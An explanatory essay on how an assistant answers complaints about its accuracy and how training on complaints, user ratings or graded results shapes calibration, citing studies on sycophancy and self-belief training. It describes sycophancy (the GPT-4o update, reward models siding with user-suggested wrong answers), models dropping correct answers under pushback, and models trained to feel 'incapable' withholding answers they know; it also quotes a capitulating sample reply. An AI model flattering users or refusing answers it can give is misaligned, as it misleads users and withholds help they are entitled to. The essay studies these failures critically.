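A warning is useful only if it helps the user decide what to check. If ten tax answers all carry a disclaimer and each takes ten minutes to verify, the user must either spend 100 minutes checking or ignore the disclaimer. Marking only three doubtful answers would cut the time to 30 minutes.

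Meyer and colleagues warn that numbers can mislead as well, because people may trust a precise confidence figure too much even when a model is well calibrated on average. Their study had no human participants, so this is a plausible concern, not a measured effect. But they did show how such trust could lead a reader to miss an error. DeepSeek Flash wrote 100 claims about well-known people and gave its confidence in each. Its confidence averaged 92% on the claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% on the five that Wikipedia contradicted. One of those five had a confidence of at least 90%, so a reader who checked only the claims below 90% would have missed it.

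A general admission of weakness may also lead users to reject correct answers. Vafa and colleagues found that people generalize from a model's mistakes to other questions in ways that often don't match how language models perform. A user who hears "I'm not reliable on tax" might reasonably throw out seven correct answers along with three wrong ones. If the assistant instead says "I used last year's figure for the standard deduction," the user can tell which answers need correcting.

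### Three replies to the tax complaint

The user has written, "You are bad at tax law. You got three of my questions wrong." An assistant that simply gives in might reply:

> You're right, and I'm sorry. I'm not reliable on tax law. Please take all your tax questions to a professional.

This humble-sounding reply accepts a claim about a whole field on the basis of three reported errors. It also leaves the three answers uncorrected, and the user may already have copied them onto a return. An assistant that had answered 164 of 200 questions correctly would be conveying much less confidence than its evidence supports. If the stakes are high, the referral may still be good advice, but the assistant should give the stakes as the reason.

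An assistant that defends itself might reply:

> I perform well on tax questions, and I stand by my answers.

The first half could be true without supporting the second, because an assistant with a good record still makes mistakes. The reply also contains no new evidence about the disputed answers.

A better reply starts with the answers themselves. Suppose that the assistant has looked them up and found two errors:

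> I checked the three answers against this year's IRS instructions. Two were wrong because I had used last year's standard deduction, and I'm sorry about that. The corrected figures are below. Any other answer that used the standard deduction will need the same correction. The third, about your dental bill, matches the instructions, but if you have a source that disagrees with any of this, I can compare them. In testing, this model got 164 of 200 tax questions right, so other mistakes are possible.

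The apology covers the two errors the assistant has confirmed. The test result gives the user a realistic idea of how often to expect mistakes, and the question about the total helps the assistant weigh the complaint. Because the two errors have the same cause, the assistant can also correct answers the user hasn't complained about.

What the assistant tells the user should depend on what it knows. If it has no measurements of its accuracy on tax, it should say so and leave out the test result. If all three answers match the instructions, it should show the user the relevant lines and ask where the other figures came from. An assistant that can't look anything up mustn't claim to have checked, but it can still redo the calculations, identify the figures that change every year, and tell the user which lines of the form to compare before filing.

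## Training a model on complaints and statements about its weaknesses

A complaint affects the answers in the conversation where it is made, but if a developer trains a model on complaints, the training can change how the model answers everyone, including people who never ask about the subject of the complaints. What the model learns depends on whether the data contain users' ratings, measured results or statements about its weaknesses.

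| Training data | Example | What the training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about the model | "I'm not good at tax law" | Saying similar things, true or not |
| User ratings and complaints | A thumbs-down on a tax answer | Replies that users like |
| Measured outcomes | 164 right answers out of 200 | Confidence that matches results |

Developers usually train a model on statements by supervised fine-tuning. They show it example replies and adjust it to make those replies more probable. This process doesn't check whether the examples are true, so a model that gets 95% of tax questions right can learn to call itself bad at tax as easily as one that gets 60% right. To train on ratings, developers typically use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score can also come from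 checking whether the answers are correct, and the model can then score higher by expressing confidence that matches its results.

### Statements that the model is weak

The October 2026 study *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* shows how far the effects of such statements can spread. It builds on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes how a person reacts to events, explains them and copes with them. The researchers had GPT-4o write short first-person reactions to 173 everyday situations, such as a late bus, from the perspective of six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the opposite of each. They then trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on the roughly 343 reactions for one belief at a time.

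The models next chose among six replies, one for each belief, in new situations written by clinicians. These situations called for different kinds of response from the training examples, such as how the speaker would cope or why something had happened. Before training, the models chose the reply for a given belief 17% of the time on average. After training on that belief, they chose it 14 to 24 percentage points more often, depending on the model.

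None of the training examples asked a factual question, and only three of the 173 situations concerned knowing something or being tested. Even so, the training changed how models answered such questions. The researchers tested this on three of the ten models, one of which they had trained three times from different random starting points. They used 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and added "I don't know" as an option. Without that option, the "incapable" and "capable" versions of each model knew almost the same amount, with accuracy differing by at most 2.2 points. The table covers only the questions that both versions answered correctly, and gives the average probability of choosing "I don't know" once it was available:

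| Model | "Incapable" version | "Capable" version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first run | 9.8% | 3.1% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second run | 12.1% | 4.4% | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, third run | 12.9% | 3.7% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 4.0 |

The "incapable" versions withheld answers they could give, which is a measurable form of misplaced humility. The ratios compare two trained versions, so they don't measure how far either had moved from the original model. But the researchers had predicted that beliefs about competence would affect abstention more than the other beliefs would, and they did in all five cases.

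The "incapable" versions were also 9 to 14 points more likely to stop trying after being told that an answer was wrong, and they stated lower confidence. Models trained to think themselves worthless lost about as much confidence or more in most cases, so the drop was not specific to beliefs about competence. After pushback, the "incapable" Llama versions changed their answers 11 to 47 points more often than the "capable" ones, while Qwen and Gemma showed almost no difference.

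During training, the instructions cast the model as an ordinary person talking with a counselor. When the researchers replaced those instructions with a standard assistant instruction or removed them, 44% to 88% of the shift in beliefs remained. Putting the belief in the prompt, without this training, also made three of the four models tested this way more likely to choose "I don't know", so an operator could cause the same problem with a sentence in the assistant's instructions.

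The study concerns a general belief in one's own incompetence. Training a model to say "I am bad at tax law" could have a narrower effect. The replies were synthetic and in English, and each set expressed a single belief, whereas a developer's real data would be mixed. All the models were open, and those tested on factual questions were small. The researchers also didn't test whether evidence of success, such as a good record in a domain, would undo the effect. Still, a developer who trains a model on self-deprecating replies has good reason to check its behavior on subjects those replies never mention.

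### What user ratings reward

User ratings are based on actual answers, but only a small minority of users give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined Cider Chat, a chat tool for programmers, where users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns, in about 2% of conversations. About 0.2% of users' messages were extremely negative and 0.03% extremely positive, so a developer who trained a model on the most emotional messages would be using far more negative messages than positive ones.

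Users' feedback also misses errors that they have no way of seeing. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small Qwen3 models do 30 simulated tasks a day and train each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. In the customer service tasks, the simulated customers saw the conversation but not the company's database, so they couldn't tell whether the model had done what they asked. The judge, a separate model, relied on the customers' reactions. It interpreted them correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the model. A real user could likewise thank an assistant for a tax calculation and file the return without knowing the calculation was wrong.

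Such mistakes accumulated in a shopping simulation. Over 97 two-week runs, Kongsilp found a correlation of −0.81 between the share of failures among a model's training examples and its final performance. One judge mistook polite remarks from disappointed customers for approval, and three of the five models that learned from it collapsed. A later judge first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the five models that learned from this judge performed about as well as models trained on true outcomes, but by day 60 they were doing no better than models that judged their own work. The study used simulated users and measured task success, not calibration.

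Even users who can judge an answer may reward it for agreeing with them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or adopt their views. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI completed on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

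OpenAI missed the problem partly because its checks relied on the same kind of approval. In a trial before the launch, users seemed to like the new model, and it scored well on standard evaluations. Some expert testers had said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update anyway. The update included other changes besides the use of ratings, so the episode doesn't show how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

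A small preference for agreement can have a large effect, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that a user complains about a correct tax answer, and the model can either agree that it was wrong or show why it was right. If 60% of raters prefer the reply that agrees, the standard formula for learning a reward from comparisons gives that reply an advantage of

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original model. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the agreeing reply by e^(0.41/β). With β = 0.1, a model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree about 94% of the time afterward. If only 40% of raters preferred agreement, the same training would almost eliminate the agreeing reply.

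Training on preferences can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly concludes, from a mathematical analysis, that sycophancy grows when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the original model's highest-scoring ones. This is a real risk because a user's suggestions can easily change the scores given by reward models, which developers train to predict people's preferences. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on MMLU questions where they had favored the right answer. When the user suggested a wrong answer, they switched to favoring it in 22% to 55% of cases.

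Recent evidence suggests that ratings are only part of the explanation. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of small open models. Training on preferences raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Before that stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. The preferred replies tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones in all three families, but supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples. Many of those examples were written by stronger models that had been through preference training themselves, so people's ratings may have had an indirect influence.

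Leaning towards a suggested answer and giving up an answer when a user objects may be two different habits. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models. Before any training as assistants, all the original models leaned towards an answer suggested along with the question, especially if a professor suggested it. But they mostly kept an answer they had already given when a user merely objected. Every version with further training gave up its answers more often. When the objection named another answer, most of these versions abandoned firmly held answers about as readily as weakly held ones.

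The other study found that original models did often abandon correct answers, but its users argued back in up to four increasingly forceful messages, and many of the answers were free text. Both studies imply that a developer can't prevent sycophancy just by leaving out thumbs-up data. The second also suggests that training on complaints can teach a model to apologize without teaching it which answers were wrong, if the examples show the assistant apologizing whenever a user objects.

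Feedback still has value. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares replies that a model revised using a user's feedback with replies it revised from the conversation alone, and concludes that users supply information models miss. A thumbs-down on a tax answer is a good reason to check that answer, but until someone has checked it, the thumbs-down is a poor training label for whether the answer was wrong.

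### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

Measured outcomes avoid this problem because the score depends on whether the answers are right. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, September 2026) reports training ten open models to predict, before answering, their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The researchers split the questions by topic, so a topic used in training, such as physics, never appeared in the test.

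Before training, the correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy on the test topics was only 0.04. After training, it was 0.73. Part of this gain may come from a change in how the researchers measured confidence. The untrained models stated a number in words, while the trained models' confidence was read directly from their internal activity.

The higher correlation concealed two different skills. One is predicting accuracy, which here means the probability that the model gives to the right option. The other is predicting the model's consistency, which is how strongly it favors one option, right or wrong. Yax and colleagues define consistency as

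1 − H / log(M),

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. If a model gives one of four options 97% and each of the others 1%, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong, so consistency can't distinguish knowledge from a firmly held mistake.

In arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, confidence tracked accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. In medicine, where the test topics were further from the training topics, the correlation was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The model was far too confident on medical questions that it reliably got wrong. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when tested on science or medicine.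 Across all test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

For a user with tax questions, this matters most when the model gives outdated answers with high confidence. If it learned last year's standard deduction, it may give that figure every time. A model trained to predict its accuracy on contract law would probably assign high confidence to the wrong deduction, but training on graded tax answers could teach it to predict that such answers are often wrong. This is an extrapolation from small models that answered without reasoning. Training them to predict their accuracy produced versions that could not answer questions at all.

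### Learning when to ask for help

A practical assistant has to judge its ability and also do the work. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, June 2026) examined whether training a model to make that judgment makes it worse at the work. Six open models learned to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. The training labels were based on five attempts by the model at each problem. A mathematics problem counted as solvable if any attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were, because multiple-choice answers are easier to guess.

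The results for Qwen3-4B show why the training method matters. The decision score is macro F1, which averages performance on the two decisions, so a model that attempts everything scores badly. A perfect score is 1.

| Training | Decision score, mathematics | Ability kept | Decision score, science | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Examples with only the right decision | 0.41 | 13% | 0.31 | 21% |
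| Examples with a stronger model's explanation | 0.64 | 96% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

Supervised fine-tuning on the bare decisions destroyed most of this model's ability to solve problems, so the labels, which had been correct for the original model, no longer described the trained one. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own reasoning and decision, gaining a point for a correct decision and losing one for a mistake. This preserved its ability and, on average, that of the other five models. Fine-tuning on bare decisions did better in some cases, such as mathematics for Qwen3-8B, so it doesn't always cause this damage.

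The trained judgment was partly specific to the model making it. On 722 programming problems, the decisions of two Qwen models had correlations of 0.22 to 0.32 with their own success after the researchers allowed for how often another model, OLMoE, had solved each problem. The decisions' correlations with OLMoE's success, after allowing for the Qwen model's own, were only 0.04 to 0.09. The studies by Blandfort and Pawar and by Moran and Whiting had found almost no such self-knowledge in untrained self-reports. But OLMoE was the only comparison model, and the decisions might match the success of other models similar to Qwen almost as well.

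### Does calibration carry over to other domains?

Those programming results are also evidence of transfer, because the Qwen models had trained only on mathematics or science. Before training, both attempted every programming problem. Training on mathematics raised the smaller model's decision score from 0.36 to 0.64, and training on science raised the larger one's from 0.41 to 0.63. Transfer from mathematics to science was less reliable. The larger model scored 0.51 on science after training on mathematics, compared with 0.64 after training on science.

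Deciding which problems to attempt is easier than giving an accurate probability. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, tested several ways of training confidence during reinforcement learning. One of them, called RLCR, gives each answer the reward

a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A wrong answer costs 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. If the model is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 when it says 70% and 0.25 when it says 90%, so it earns most by being honest.

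The table gives the calibration error of Qwen3-8B before and after this training, where 0 is perfect:

| Trained on | Error in mathematics | Error in programming |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.472 | 0.418 |
| Mathematics | 0.159 | 0.228 |
| Programming | 0.170 | 0.075 |

Training on programming helped almost as much in mathematics as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics was much less helpful in programming, where it left an error three times as large as training on programming did. That error was still only slightly more than half the original, so training on another domain was much better than no training.

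Calibration training also carries over to domains it left out, though again less well. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B answer each question many times. They measured how often answers with a given level of agreement were right, then trained the models to state that figure as their confidence. GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error on school mathematics fell from 0.75 to 0.04, with no overall change in accuracy across the trained domains. Both models' calibration also improved, but by less, in law, medicine and common misconceptions, which were not in the training.

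Training the models to state their probability of being right didn't reliably help them choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right, or vice versa. Training on both tasks brought broader gains. Judging that a domain is a weakness often requires comparing it with others, so a model that gives accurate probabilities for individual tax questions might still be poor at judging whether it is weaker in tax or chemistry.

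Other methods also give mixed results. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a separate confidence model trained on mathematics stayed well calibrated on factual questions. But predictors that read a model's internal activity did not transfer consistently between factual recall, logic and mathematics in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026). Developers therefore can't assume that a correction learned in one domain will work in another, though it sometimes does.

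### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have trained a model on real users' complaints about one domain and then measured its calibration in that domain and in others. Kongsilp's work comes closest, but it used simulated users and didn't measure calibration.

The effects of such training therefore have to be inferred from related studies. If the examples were complaints about tax answers followed by apologies, the model would probably apologize more readily and decline more questions, including some it could answer, and this change might spread well beyond tax. If the examples were graded answers to tax questions, the model's confidence would probably become more accurate on similar questions, with smaller and less predictable gains in other domains. How far either effect would spread in a large current assistant is unknown.

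### A recipe for the training data

A developer can still use complaints safely by using them to choose what to test. If several users say that the assistant gets the medical expense deduction wrong, the developer can collect questions about that deduction, including ones nobody has complained about, have experts mark the assistant's answers against the official instructions, and use those marks as the labels.

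The training data should include successes as well as errors. Suppose the developer marks 200 tax answers and finds 164 right and 36 wrong. A model trained to predict its accuracy from the 36 errors alone could fit them perfectly by giving 0% confidence to every tax answer. Its Brier score on the full set would be 0.82, compared with 0.15 for a model that always said 82%. Complaints are similarly biased because users mostly report failures. Recording the total number of questions and keeping every result prevents this bias. Having the model attempt each question several times makes the labels more precise, so that a question it gets right four times out of five has a target of 80%.

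Any statement about the model's weakness should name the version, the date and the test, so that it doesn't go out of date:

> In October 2026, version 5.1 answered 164 of 200 questions on US individual tax correctly, and 9 of a further 20 on the medical deduction.

Writing about the model in the third person probably also helps keep self-doubt from spreading, though it isn't enough by itself. In the study of first-person reactions, Llama 3.1 8B still showed about three-quarters of the shift when the same sentences were presented as another person's thoughts, and half when they were presented as examples on a worksheet. Replacing some of the replies with neutral ones also weakened the effect. Putting the record in the assistant's instructions is often better than training on it, because the developer can update the instructions whenever the results change.

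The developer also needs to test the model in domains that the training data leave out. One should be close to tax, such as contract law, and others far from it, such as organic chemistry and Python. The model should be strong in at least one of them, because unjustified doubt does the most damage there. The tax test should include topics absent from training and questions that the model consistently gets wrong, such as those that depend on this year's thresholds.

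The comparison should include a copy of the model trained on the same amount of neutral text, because fine-tuning on almost anything can disturb calibration. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports a test in which ordinary fine-tuning worsened the Brier score of stated confidence by 14.7 points, and the paper's gentler method still worsened it by 9.1. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that calibration can change considerably after one extra pass through the training data. The developer should therefore grade new answers from the final version rather than rely on labels from before training.

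Suppose the model's confidence on new tax questions falls from 90% to 82%, which matches its accuracy there. If its confidence on Python questions also falls from 90% to 82%, although it still gets 92% of them right, the training has lowered its confidence in general. The developer should then discard that version and correct the model's confidence figures for tax outside the model, with a map fitted to the graded tax answers.
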